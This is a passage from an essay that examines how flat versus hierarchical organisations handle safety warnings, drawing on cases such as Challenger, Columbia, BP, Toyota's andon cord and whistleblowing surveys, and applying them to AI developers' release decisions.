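GitHub, which hosts software projects, had few managers in the early 2010s and let employees choose much of their own work. In March 2014 an engineer, Julie Ann Horvath, left and said publicly that she had faced harassment and intimidation. Her allegations concerned a co-founder, his wife and another engineer. The co-founder's wife did not work for the company but was often in the office.

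The company then quickly put the co-founder, Tom Preston-Werner, and the engineer on leave, barred Preston-Werner's wife from the office and hired an outside investigator. In April the chief executive, Chris Wanstrath, announced that the investigation had found no evidence of gender-based harassment or retaliation by the couple, but had found mistakes and errors of judgement. Preston-Werner resigned. A week later, Wanstrath added that Preston-Werner had disregarded workplace complaints while chief executive, a post he had held until that January.

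That later finding is the one relevant to escalation. With few managers in between, employees could easily reach the founders, but they had few other people to turn to if their complaint was about the founders. GitHub did not have an experienced head of human resources until January 2014. Someone in an independent role might have dealt with the complaints while they were still internal. GitHub brought in more managers over the next few years.

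The GitHub case is weaker evidence about flat companies than people sometimes suggest. Uber had both managers and a human resources department, yet in 2017 the engineer Susan Fowler wrote that it had dismissed her complaints of harassment. A separate department helps little if it protects the people it should investigate. Both cases also concerned how people treated a colleague, and a technical warning may be easier to raise because it need not accuse anyone. However, a warning that would delay a founder's favourite project could meet much the same reaction.

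### Teams that watch their members

James Barker's *Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993) is the best-known study of what can replace a boss. It follows a small electronics manufacturer, given the pseudonym ISE, that reorganised its workers into self-managing teams in 1988. The teams first agreed on broad values, such as getting products to customers on time. Over the next few years they turned these values into detailed rules on matters such as attendance, which team members enforced on one another.

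Members stayed late to finish orders and confronted colleagues who arrived a few minutes after the shift began. One worker recalled that he could once relax when the supervisor was away, but now the whole team could see what he was doing. Barker concluded that the workers controlled each other more tightly than the old managers had. This control was also harder to resist, because the workers had helped to make the rules and thought of them as their own.

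Such pressure could be very good for safety if the team's strongest rule were never to skip a test. The ISE teams, however, had built much of their identity around delivering on time. In a team like that, someone who wants to delay a delivery has to disappoint the people they depend on for help and approval, and can't blame the rule on a distant manager. Barker did not study safety warnings, so this is an inference, but his account explains how people could still be afraid to object in a team without a boss.

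Similarly, at 11 of the high-accident mines studied, members of the workers' own safety committees said they were reluctant to support management when it reprimanded miners for unsafe acts, even if the reprimand was justified. According to Peters, other miners usually reacted with hostility when committee members did support management. These mines had managers, so peer pressure is not unique to self-managing firms, but a self-managing firm relies on peers to do most of the correcting.

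### Hidden ranks and written roles

Jo Freeman argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s about women's liberation groups, that no group is really without structure. Members have different talents, backgrounds and friendships. If the group refuses to set rules for making decisions, friends who talk outside meetings will tend to make the decisions. Newcomers can't easily challenge these friends, who officially have no power and hold no position from which they could be removed.

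Freeman's informal elites were often just groups of friends who happened to be active in the same cause, not conspiracies. Her argument is about knowledge as much as power, because only insiders know how decisions are made. An engineer at a loosely run AI developer might post a warning in the official channel, unaware that the people who make the decisions had already settled the release date over dinner. Freeman proposed explicit structure under the group's control, in which members delegate specific tasks by democratic procedures, hold the people who do them answerable to the group, rotate the jobs and share information widely.

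Advocates of holacracy, the system that Zappos adopted, largely accept Freeman's diagnosis and say that holacracy's written roles help solve the problem. Its rulebook, called the constitution, also makes each person responsible for noticing "tensions" (gaps between how things are and how they could be) and trying to resolve them. Someone with a tension can ask someone in another role to act, or propose a change to the roles and policies. A facilitator takes people's questions, reactions and objections in turn, which makes it harder for popular members to talk a proposal down.

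This is an improvement on a company that only tells everyone to speak up, because employees are required to raise problems and the colleagues who receive them have a duty to respond. But a duty to raise tensions doesn't make people feel safe enough to do it. People who dislike a tension that a colleague raises can also deal with it politely and change nothing.

The rules on objections matter more for dangerous work. Under holacracy, people may not block a proposal just because they think it unwise. They have to show that the proposal itself would cause harm by limiting one of their own roles. If the harm is only possible, they generally have to show that it could become serious before the group could adapt. These rules keep needless worry from holding up change at a company making shoes, which can reverse most decisions. A dangerous model release could cause harm too quickly to correct and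 so would meet the test for possible harm, but an engineer without a safety-related role might still have no valid objection.

These objections also apply to changes in roles and policies. Releasing a product on Tuesday is an operational decision, which the person whose role covers releases can usually make alone. A tester could stop that person only if an existing policy required the tester's agreement.

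Holacracy has an emergency clause that lets people act outside their authority if they believe in good faith that doing so will prevent more trouble than it causes and there is no time to ask permission. They must then explain what they did, and stop if the affected role-holder asks them to. A tester could use this clause to halt a release, but an impatient researcher could also use it to justify making one, which would reintroduce the unilateralist's curse. A developer that adopted such a clause should probably limit it to stopping work.

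### Staff who wait for instructions

Valkiainen (2026), in *Enabling Human Flourishing and Organizational Antifragility Through Unlearning the Learned Helplessness*, argues that researchers have too readily assumed that employees will use authority once a company gives it to them. Many employees have spent years under managers who made the decisions, and they keep their habits of waiting and asking after those managers are gone.

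The dissertation explains this through learned helplessness, an idea from the psychologists Steven Maier and Martin Seligman. In their early experiments, dogs that had received electric shocks they couldn't escape later made little effort to avoid shocks they could escape. Maier and Seligman later revised the theory, arguing that passivity is the natural response to prolonged distress and that animals have to learn that they have control. The revised theory implies that a company's staff would need to use their authority and see it work, and that just announcing they have it would not be enough.

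Valkiainen developed the account through action research, taking part in an organisation's move to self-management while studying it. Employees had to recognise their authority, accept it and then use it. Three conditions helped them do this: clear role boundaries and responsibilities, a sense of purpose that led people to act on their own initiative, and the ability to handle complex social interaction. Employees could no longer refer decisions to a boss, which caused both strain and growth.

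This suggests a different explanation for silence from those in the experiments and models. An engineer who finds an alarming result may not think of stopping a release as something they can do, even if they are neither afraid nor counting on somebody else to act. Drills would be a sensible response. If testers had to halt a minor release every few months, they would learn how to do it and see that nobody punished them.

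The evidence is rather thin for a general claim, since it comes from close study of one transition, and a participating researcher may see what the theory predicts. Two of the dissertation's three studies are conceptual, deriving what holacracy's practices should do if people follow them. AI researchers may also be less passive than most employees. French-Owen's colleagues at OpenAI started projects without asking anybody. But starting a project is enjoyable and brings credit, and stopping one is neither enjoyable nor credited, so people who readily start projects could still feel helpless to stop one.

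### Which cases become famous

Gore and Morning Star are famous partly because they lasted. Goodman followed up 1970s projects that, like Rushton, had tried to give workers more control. Five or more years after they began, at least 75% had stopped functioning, including every one in a unionised workplace. The companies that visitors admire decades later are the ones that survived when most attempts ended, and they may have had unusual founders or markets as well as good rules.

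Most of the projects ended for reasons other than failure to meet their original aims. Job satisfaction usually rose and absence fell, while productivity improved in about half of them. Goodman attributes their later decline to factors such as sponsors leaving, new workers never learning the system, and early rewards losing their appeal. An AI developer's informal safety practices could disappear in the same way. If staff raise concerns because one founder always listens, the practice may end when the founder leaves, and recent hires may never have known about it.

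The AES and GitHub cases became well known because a falsified test and a public resignation attract attention. A self-managing team that quietly fixes a fault doesn't, and nobody writes a case study of a fraud that stayed hidden. Counting the favourable and unfavourable stories therefore doesn't show how often self-management succeeds or fails at handling a warning.

Companies have also rarely adopted self-management with danger in mind. Lee and Edmondson relate that Tony Hsieh, the chief executive of Zappos, told an interviewer he wanted holacracy because productivity per employee had fallen as the company grew. Cities become more productive as they grow, and he hoped a self-organising company would too. Of the cases here, only workers at Rushton faced a daily risk of death, and their foremen kept responsibility for safety. BP's decentralised business units faced worse dangers, but they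 had ordinary managers.

Even a long record without disaster is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. Gore has survived for 68 years, but a company with a 2% risk of ruin every year would have about a one in four chance of surviving that long, so several long-lived companies could easily have carried that much risk. A developer whose worst accident could kill large numbers of people would need a far lower risk, and no company's history is long enough to show that its risk is that low.

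## How safety-critical industries arrange the power to stop

Charles Perrow's doubt that an organisation can be centralised and decentralised at once grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where over half of the reactor core melted. Four things failed, three of which had failed before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

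The encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* describes how Perrow sorted technologies by two properties, complexity and tight coupling. A system is complex if its parts can interact in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled if faults spread quickly because there is little slack and no time to wait. Operators of a complex system need freedom to act, because only those close to a fault can make sense of it. Tight coupling instead requires immediate obedience to people at the top, because only they can see the state of the whole system. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow thought it "difficult, and perhaps impossible" to organise for both. He argued that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the most dangerous of these systems.

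His chart of industries classes space missions and nuclear plants as both complex and tightly coupled. Research firms are complex but loosely coupled, like universities, where people can usually delay or retract a mistaken decision. An AI developer may fit both categories at different times. A failed experiment seldom harms anything else, so a loose structure can work for research. But once the company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them.

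Perrow's theory applies to only a minority of accidents. He thought most accidents, even in risky industries, were ordinary failures that people could have prevented, including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. So even if he is right about the dilemma, better organisation could still prevent most accidents.

### Halting flights on an aircraft carrier

The best-known reply to Perrow, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), draws on considerable time spent aboard US Navy aircraft carriers. Flight operations ran as if the ship were fairly flat, although a carrier has a steep hierarchy on paper and the researchers had expected a constant series of formal orders. Officers planned the next day's flying by arguing in person and over the phone, and a superior settled the matter by direct order only when they deadlocked, which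 was rare. Authority shifted with the task during the day, and young officers had to learn the details of their jobs from experienced specialists below them in rank.

In the proper circumstances, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations immediately, without asking a superior. Officers might review or criticise the decision later, but they did not punish sailors for being wrong and often congratulated them publicly for being right.

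This partly answers Perrow, because stopping a system usually takes less knowledge than running it. A sailor who sees debris in the path of an aircraft doesn't need to understand the rest of the ship to call a stop. People with a wider view can decide what to do next once the immediate danger has passed. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance if aircraft waiting to land are short of fuel, so sailors need training in when to do it.

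The formal hierarchy seems to have helped. Relative rank was largely stable and followed known rules, and Rochlin and colleagues rarely saw officers hoard information or undermine one another. This fits Greer and colleagues' finding that hierarchy does more harm when people can move up or down the ranking.

The right to halt was also only one of many checks. Up to a dozen people might listen as crews set the machinery that catches each landing aircraft. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the carrier Enterprise. These required about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft.

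The study has serious limitations as evidence about structure, because its researchers had no comparison group of carriers organised differently and were writing about their hosts in a Navy journal. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that units such as flight operations don't necessarily represent the larger organisations they belong to. The political scientist Scott Sagan later tested both theories against accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons, and found Perrow's more convincing.

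Rochlin and colleagues also noticed that the Navy, which let any sailor halt flying, was "visibly reluctant" to admit that a ship wasn't ready. One carrier lost two weeks of preparation to cost-cutting and had to finish its training during a demanding exercise, at visibly higher risk to the crew. Delaying the release of an AI model is more like postponing a deployment, which upsets plans made much higher in the chain of command, than like halting flights for a few minutes, which disrupts one deck.

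### Pulling the cord at Toyota

Assembly-line workers at Toyota can call for a stop by pulling a cord or pressing a button connected to a signal board called an andon. According to a popular story, any worker can stop the entire factory this way. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) corrects the story, drawing largely on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier:

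1. A worker notices a problem and pulls the cord. An alarm sounds, and a yellow light shows the team leader where to go.
2. The line keeps moving towards a fixed position, the end of one complete work cycle. The team leader has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds to get there and help.
3. If they solve the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops. Most pulls end this way.
4. If they don't, the line stops at the fixed position. Only one segment of it stops, and small stocks of work between segments, amounting to no more than about ten minutes in total, keep the others going for a while.
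5. Once they have solved the problem, the segment restarts and everyone gets back into step.

Workers are between tasks at the fixed position, so stopping there doesn't interrupt a job halfway through and cause another defect. The delay also makes the decision to pull easier, because the worker is only asking for help and doesn't have to be sure a stop is justified. If nobody comes, the line stops, so a busy or reluctant team leader can't overrule the worker by doing nothing, the way a manager can block a warning by not passing it on.

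Workers on an assembly line can have a reason not to pull the cord when they see a defect. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) observes that pulling it lights a lamp showing the worker's station number and brings a supervisor over, while ignoring the defect has no immediate consequence for the worker. The system depends on the supervisor arriving without irritation and treating a false alarm as useful, even when the same worker has been wrong twice in a row.

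Ford bought similar cords for a new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. In 2007 the BBC reported that workers there pulled them twice a week, compared with about 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky. Gemba Academy puts the figure for Toyota in Kentucky at 5,000 pulls a day, so the two sources may be counting different things. Ford is very unlikely to have had only a thousandth as many problems as Toyota, and the BBC blamed its low number of pulls on generations of mistrust between workers and managers.

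Liker told Lean Blog that Ford had tried hard to copy the whole system, working with former Toyota staff and creating team leaders to answer the calls. Ford's finance department then said it would compare the plant with a sister plant that had no team leaders, and might abolish the role if the leaders didn't prove their value. Liker thinks the approach would have worked given time, though he can't prove it. A company that wants to save money by removing supervisors could easily make the same mistake, because people who spend much of their day ready to answer a call look idle.

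### Crash tests at Daihatsu

Toyota's corporate group handled warnings about its safety tests much less well. In April 2023 a whistleblower reported cheating at Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary (Carrier Management, 2024). Investigators found 174 irregularities in 64 models, some dating back to 1989 (Fortune, 2023). Employees were under intense pressure to pass crash tests on the first attempt, because each extra test destroyed another vehicle. AFP's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests* quotes the head of the investigating committee, who described the mindset as "No failure can be forgiven".

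Toyota's chairman, Akio Toyoda, acknowledged some truth in the claim that affiliated companies found it hard to speak up to Toyota (The Japan News' *Speaking out could be ‘difficult’ at Toyota, chairman says* (2024)). Toyota then applied its production methods to certification, the testing and paperwork needed for government approval. It found that certifying a single model required 1,300 pages of documents and that schedule pressure built up on the staff who did the tests (Toyota Times' *Ongoing Certification Issues* (2024)).

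An AI developer's safety tests are more like these crash tests than like assembly-line work. They come late in development, only specialists can run them, and a failure may delay the product. Evidently, employees may falsify a result to avoid causing a major stop, even in a corporate group famous for welcoming small ones.

### The night before Challenger

Hierarchies can fail even when people speak up clearly and in time. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26°F. They feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. The company told NASA not to launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature in its flight experience.

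The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed what happened next. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled at the recommendation but would not launch against it, so Thiokol could have prevented the launch by standing by its recommendation. Thiokol's staff asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, then asked the head of engineering, Bob Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol told NASA it could launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

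Lund later testified that Thiokol usually had to prove that it was ready to fly, but that evening its staff had tried to prove that the motor would fail and couldn't. The evidence was ambiguous because hot gas had leaked past a seal on an earlier launch at 75°F too, and Boisjoly had no data to quantify the danger. Under the usual rule, that uncertainty would have been a reason to delay the launch.

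Thiokol's initial advice against launching didn't reach the senior NASA officials who approved the launch either. Stanley Reinartz, who managed shuttle projects at NASA's Marshall centre, confirmed that he had decided not to escalate it, although his deputy thought the programme manager should know. The commission thought the officials would very probably have waited had they known all the facts.

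The senior NASA managers who approved Challenger's launch did not know that launches were formally restricted because of earlier damage to the booster seals. Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager in charge of the boosters, had imposed the restriction and then waived it for six launches in a row. A rule that blocks dangerous work does little good if the person responsible for getting the work done can also waive it.

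### Requests for pictures of Columbia

After Challenger, the commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA and independence from the programmes it checked. NASA created an office in July 1986 but did not give it direct authority, and its safety staff still depended on other programmes for money. Seventeen years later, foam from the fuel tank struck Columbia's left wing during launch. NASA engineers and managers made three separate requests for images of the wing in orbit, according to the accident board's account in Spaceflight Now. The board counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

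The managers running the space shuttle Columbia's final mission declined to get images that might have shown whether damage had put the shuttle in danger. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the engineers assessing the damage then had to prove the danger without those images. Worried e-mails circulated among colleagues but never reached the mission's managers, and a 40-minute briefing on the damage shrank to a three-minute item at the managers' meeting. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven.

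NASA had assured the board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board concluded that this did not reflect reality. Even a request for a photograph failed, though it did not require stopping anything.

The board found that information gets shorter and simpler as it rises through a hierarchy, and sometimes disappears. But it also criticised an informal chain of command that operated outside NASA's rules. The team assessing the damage was expert, well led and largely decentralised, but it had a vague mandate and little direct connection to the managers in charge. Researchers in a flat company could likewise be free to investigate a danger but have nobody obliged to answer them.

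Safety staff were supposed to check the programmes' work but mostly stayed silent. Programmes bought safety services from NASA's centres, so safety staff depended for their budgets on the programmes they checked. One official represented a centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety, and had to write an independent assessment of his own activities.

The board's main remedy was an independent technical authority, a body of engineers that would set the technical requirements and have sole authority over exceptions to them. These engineers would have an equal say with the programme managers, who have to worry about money and deadlines. A booster manager could no longer waive a restriction on his own boosters. The board's summary, which Spaceflight Now also published, called for a safety organisation with authority over all levels of safety oversight as well.

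As evidence, the board pointed to organisations that already separated these roles. The US Navy had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Rockets that the independent Aerospace Corporation checked for the Air Force failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. But the two groups of rockets may also have differed in age, design and budget. The Navy's record is also less conclusive than it looks, because a programme that averaged one accident every 1,800 reactor-years would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 5,500 without any.

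Beyond its formal structure, the Navy's reactor programme used several routes for reporting problems and insisted on hearing minority opinions. If nobody disagreed, its managers had to make the critical case themselves, whereas NASA's managers treated agreement as a reason to move on.

### BP and Hopkins's argument

BP had pushed many decisions downwards before its disasters. In the 1990s it divided itself into many business units, whose leaders agreed performance targets with headquarters and had wide freedom in how to meet them. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a processing unit at its Texas City refinery overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

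Two months earlier, consultants surveying the refinery had reported that workers were exceptionally afraid of a catastrophe. In 1999, headquarters had demanded that refineries cut their fixed costs by 25%, and the site's equipment was in poor condition. The units could decide how to manage safety, but they had to meet their financial targets.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *Failure to Learn* (2008) that BP's structure had made such an accident more likely. BP rewarded business leaders mainly for production and profit. The specialists who understood explosion hazards either worked for those leaders or advised from a small central staff that could not give orders. When safety conflicted with cost, the person responsible for cost decided. That person also controlled much of what senior executives heard, so a specialist who lost the argument had no good way to appeal.

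Hopkins extended the argument in *Disastrous Decisions* (2012), about the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, where a blowout killed 11 workers on 20 April 2010. The engineers planning BP's well worked within a business organisation that was under pressure to finish it. Centralisers keep a pipe in the middle of a well so that cement can seal around it. A contractor concluded from its modelling that the well needed 21, but BP had only six of the type it wanted. An engineering manager arranged for another 15 to be flown to the rig. The operations manager objected that they were the wrong type and would take ten hours to install, and the engineering manager gave way. Investigators disagree about whether the missing centralisers contributed to the blowout.

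Workers on the rig also had the right to stop unsafe work. That evening a pressure test showed that the well was not sealed, but the people in charge of the test accepted a mistaken explanation for the readings. They carried on because they saw no reason to use their right to stop.

Hopkins proposes an independent reporting line, in which an engineer or safety specialist in a business unit answers to a more senior specialist, and so on up to an executive who reports directly to the chief executive. Specialists in this line decide one another's pay and promotion, so a business leader can't punish an unwelcome opinion. If a business leader and a specialist disagree, either can take the dispute up to someone responsible for both safety and profit, who has to settle it.

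After Deepwater Horizon, BP adopted much of this. It created a safety division whose head reported to the chief executive, placed the division's staff in its operating businesses and gave them the power to intervene.

In both NASA's centralised shuttle programme and BP's decentralised business units, people responsible for schedules or costs had power over the people who were supposed to check the work. An independent line addresses that weakness and provides the second route for warnings that helped so much in the simple chain model. The number of management layers matters less to this argument than whether the people being checked can outvote, underfund or pass over their checkers.

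### Objections to an independent line

Much of Hopkins's evidence comes from disasters. Perrow complained that when investigators find two suspicious conditions after an accident, they blame them without looking at plants that had both conditions but no accident. Many decentralised companies have never had a refinery explosion. A proper test would compare accident rates among similar companies with and without independent lines, which neither the Columbia board nor Hopkins could do with the evidence they had.

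BP had also strengthened its central safety function after Texas City, but the Deepwater Horizon disaster still happened five years later. Hopkins's supporters can answer that the new function had too little power over the engineers planning wells, and they may well be right. But the theory becomes hard to refute if they can say that any reporting line that fails wasn't independent enough. A fairer test would specify beforehand what independence requires, such as a separate budget and the power to refuse an exception.

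Some managers worry that a separate safety staff lets everyone else stop thinking about safety. This is diffusion of responsibility between departments. The Navy's reactor programme partly avoids it by making safety the job of the engineers who own the technical requirements rather than of a separate oversight office. According to Motor1, Toyota has its technology chief and quality chief share responsibility for certification. This can keep both involved if it is clear who decides when they disagree.

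Independent checkers may also know too little. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff often had to argue against people with more information and better means of analysis. Moving such staff further from the work could make this worse. The Aerospace Corporation had 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, so it could reach its own conclusions. Few companies would pay for that much duplicated expertise.

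The most awkward objection is that an independent specialist who reports to the chief executive gets a hearing, but the chief executive can still choose to go ahead. A company built around one founder would therefore also need a way to escalate concerns to a board or outside body that could overrule the founder.

Given these objections, changing who reports to whom will probably achieve little unless safety staff also have money, expertise and a clear right to refuse. But the objections don't justify putting safety staff under the managers they check.

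### Stops that take months

Toyota can encourage workers to pull the cord on a hunch because a stop takes so little time. A stop is worthwhile if the chance that the worry is justified, multiplied by the harm a stop would prevent, exceeds the loss from stopping. A one-minute stop that could prevent an hour of rework is worthwhile even when the chance of a real defect is only 2%. To justify a three-month delay to an AI release at the same odds, the harm would have to be as bad as a delay of more than twelve years. The harm from the most dangerous models would easily exceed that, but most of it would fall on outsiders, while the company and its staff would bear the delay.

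Evidence of a problem can also be harder to judge at an AI developer than at Toyota, which puts a worried researcher much closer to Boisjoly's position than to an assembly worker's. A team leader at Toyota can usually see whether a door is crooked, and the worker soon learns whether the pull was justified. An AI model might help with a dangerous task only when someone asks in a particular way, and two competent researchers could disagree about whether its answers give any real advantage. More tests may not settle the matter before the release date.

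When evidence is disputed, the burden of proof can matter more than the right to speak up or even to call a halt. Lund had the authority to hold his ground but gave way because he couldn't prove that the seals would fail. A tester at an AI developer may face the same demand for proof. An unresolved disagreement delays the release if the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, but the release goes ahead if the tester has to show that it is dangerous.

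Toyota's workers also get more practice than employees at an AI developer. They and their team leaders handle thousands of calls a week, so they quickly learn what a reasonable call looks like and how leaders react to a mistaken one. An AI developer makes only a few major releases a year, so an employee considering whether to block one may never have seen anybody try.

However, not every stop at an AI developer takes months. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can pause a run and resume it later, losing mainly the use of expensive computers. They can also switch off a faulty automated agent or hold back a single feature. Rights like those on the carrier deck seem to suit these decisions well, and a flat structure needn't hinder them, as long as someone is ready to respond. These small stops could also serve as practice for larger ones, although the Navy's reluctance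 to declare a ship unready suggests that the habit doesn't transfer automatically.

The shuttle and BP cases are the better guide for decisions about releasing a model. They support giving the power to stop a release to a specialist with independent standing rather than to everyone. A veto for every employee would also block too many safe models. BP had ordinary managers, but a loosely organised developer could easily recreate its problem by letting whichever team builds a model judge whether it is safe.

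The independence of safety researchers at an AI developer would also depend on their access to computing power. They need it to test a model thoroughly, much as NASA's engineers needed pictures of the wing. If they have to request it from the executives who want to release the model, they are in a similar position to the NASA safety staff whose work was funded by the shuttle programme.

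## What surveys and staff accounts show about reporting wrongdoing

A safety researcher whose bosses won't listen can try someone else in the company, go to a regulator or a journalist, resign, or let the matter drop. King (1999) argued in *The Implications of an Organization's Structure on Whistleblowing* that the choice depends partly on the company's structure, which earlier research on whistleblowing had largely ignored.

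### Inside or outside

King compared five structures and predicted where employees in each would report wrongdoing:

| Structure | Who hears a report | Where people report |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised, with orders coming from the top | A superior who may ignore it or retaliate | More often outside |
| Matrix, with two bosses for each employee | Either boss, though each may refer it to the other | Outside, if nobody knows which boss to tell |
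| Horizontal, with staff dealing directly across departments | A supervisor who may work in another unit | Outside, if the route seems unclear or awkward |
| Divisional, with largely autonomous departments | The immediate supervisor, then the department's manager | Inside |
| Hybrid, with business units and central support staff | Unit managers and top management | Inside |

King's horizontal structure still has a president, departments and supervisors, although it sounds the closest to a flat company. King worries that an employee's supervisor may end up in a distant unit after a reorganisation, leaving the employee with no obvious person to tell. In the centralised structure, everyone knows whom to tell, but that person may not want to hear it. Either problem might lead an engineer to call a journalist, out of fear in a tall company or out of confusion in a loosely organised one.

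King suggests that companies with unclear routes for raising concerns appoint a full-time ombudsperson who hears complaints from every department, belongs to none and can go directly to the chief executive. This resembles the independent line that Hopkins proposed after BP's disasters. However, an ombudsperson can only investigate and complain, and cannot block a release.

King had little evidence for the predictions and asked readers to treat them with caution until someone tested them. The prediction about divisions came from King's earlier study of a hospital, where nurses reported serious incidents to their immediate supervisor. If a nurse went straight to the director of nursing, the director sent the report back down. This was a clear channel, as King said, but it would be a bad one for a nurse whose complaint was about the supervisor. BP's business units also had clear lines of authority,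 but those lines led to someone responsible for cost.

### Two million reports

Since 2002, US law has required listed companies to have an internal whistleblowing system. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 of these companies, using records from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of such systems. Companies that received more reports later had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the sums were smaller.

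The opposite result would also have been plausible, since a company with more misconduct has more to report. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, interpret a large number of reports as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that well-run companies both encourage reports and break fewer rules. Stubben and Welch also couldn't read the reports, which limited their ability to distinguish serious warnings from grudges. The safest conclusion is that a developer shouldn't take a lack of reports as a sign that nothing is wrong.

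About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and 8% concerned workplace safety, so most were unlike a warning about a dangerous model. If an AI developer relied on a general hotline, a report about bioweapons might go to someone who mostly handles complaints about colleagues. That person would need to know quickly who could judge the technical claim.

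### Silence in workplace surveys

Surveys can roughly measure how many people saw misconduct and said nothing, which hotline records can't show. In 2023, 46% of more than 2,800 US employees said they had observed misconduct at work, according to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey® U.S. Trends Report* (2025). Of those who had, 64% reported it, and the rate of perceived retaliation was 49%. If the 49% applies to everyone who reported, then out of every 100 employees, 46 saw misconduct, about 29 reported it and about 14 believed they had faced retaliation.

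The share who reported what they saw had fallen from 75% in 2017 and 71% in 2020. Retaliation also fell between 2020 and 2023, so greater fear doesn't obviously explain the decline in reporting. But if the people most likely to suffer retaliation had stopped reporting, the retaliation rate among those who still reported would fall even if the workplace were no safer.

Other surveys give different figures. In Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million employee responses from 98 companies, half of the employees who witnessed misconduct didn't report it. The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024) describes a survey of 12,000 employees in 16 countries, only 25% of whom had been aware of misconduct in the past year. The surveys covered different countries and probably worded their questions differently, so an AI developer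 couldn't use any of these figures as a benchmark. But employees evidently often stay silent, even at companies with hotlines and policies.

The accountancy firm EY found that 43% of board members had kept a concern about misconduct to themselves in the previous two years, compared with 19% of employees. Board members have hardly anyone above them, so this result casts some doubt on the idea that silence is mainly due to bosses. They probably see more misconduct than ordinary employees do, which could account for much of the difference, but their position clearly doesn't free them from pressure. Four in ten board members also said they had faced retaliation over a report or had seen someone else suffer for one.

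### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) studied 30 people chosen at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but by their last report more than 80% had gone outside. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. The figure is a range because the facts were unclear in some cases.

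The lists cover people whose reports succeeded and who became well known, perhaps partly because their employers treated them badly. Someone whose manager thanked them and fixed the problem wouldn't be on them. The retaliation rate is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to an ordinary employee, though employees have probably heard of the famous cases and may judge the risk by them.

Whistleblowing also tends to be slow. At least two-thirds of the sample first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, but continuous wrongdoing with a known end typically lasted about three years. Whistleblowing is therefore more useful against a persistent problem, such as a team that routinely cuts its safety tests short, than against a dangerous result two days before a release.

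Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any resulting fine, perhaps 10% to 30% as in US financial regulation. Such rewards may discourage staff from raising concerns internally. Stubben and Welch found that accounting complaints made up a smaller share of internal reports after 2010, when a new law offered money for reporting outside the company. The timing doesn't prove that the rewards caused the decline, but if staff can earn a large sum from a regulator, a developer would need to give them some reason to try its internal channel first.

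### A comparison nobody has made

None of these studies compares self-managing firms with hierarchical ones. Smith, in *Whistleblowing and Hierarchical Bureaucracy*, observes that surveys keep using the same few measures of an organisation, such as its size and whether it has particular reporting channels. They don't usually measure who has the right to make or overrule a decision. King's predictions come closest to a theory, but they also leave out companies without managers.

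Nobody knows whether employees of self-managing firms report wrongdoing more often than other employees, or whether they suffer less for it. No reporting data support the claim that flat companies are safer because anyone can speak up, or the opposite claim.

Adding a question about structure to an existing survey would reach too few people at self-managing firms. If 1% of the 2,800 people in the American survey worked for such firms, that would be 28 people, of whom about 13 would have seen misconduct. Researchers would have to seek out these firms. They would also need a different definition of whistleblowing. King doesn't count telling a coworker, on the grounds that whistleblowing means telling someone who can bring about change. At Morning Star or Zappos, a coworker may be that person, so a researcher who used King's rule could count people as silent when they had reported to the right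 colleague.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it concentrates on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal. They asked AI companies to do four things:

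1. Not make or enforce agreements that stop people from criticising the company over risks, and not take away their money for doing so.
2. Set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. Not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

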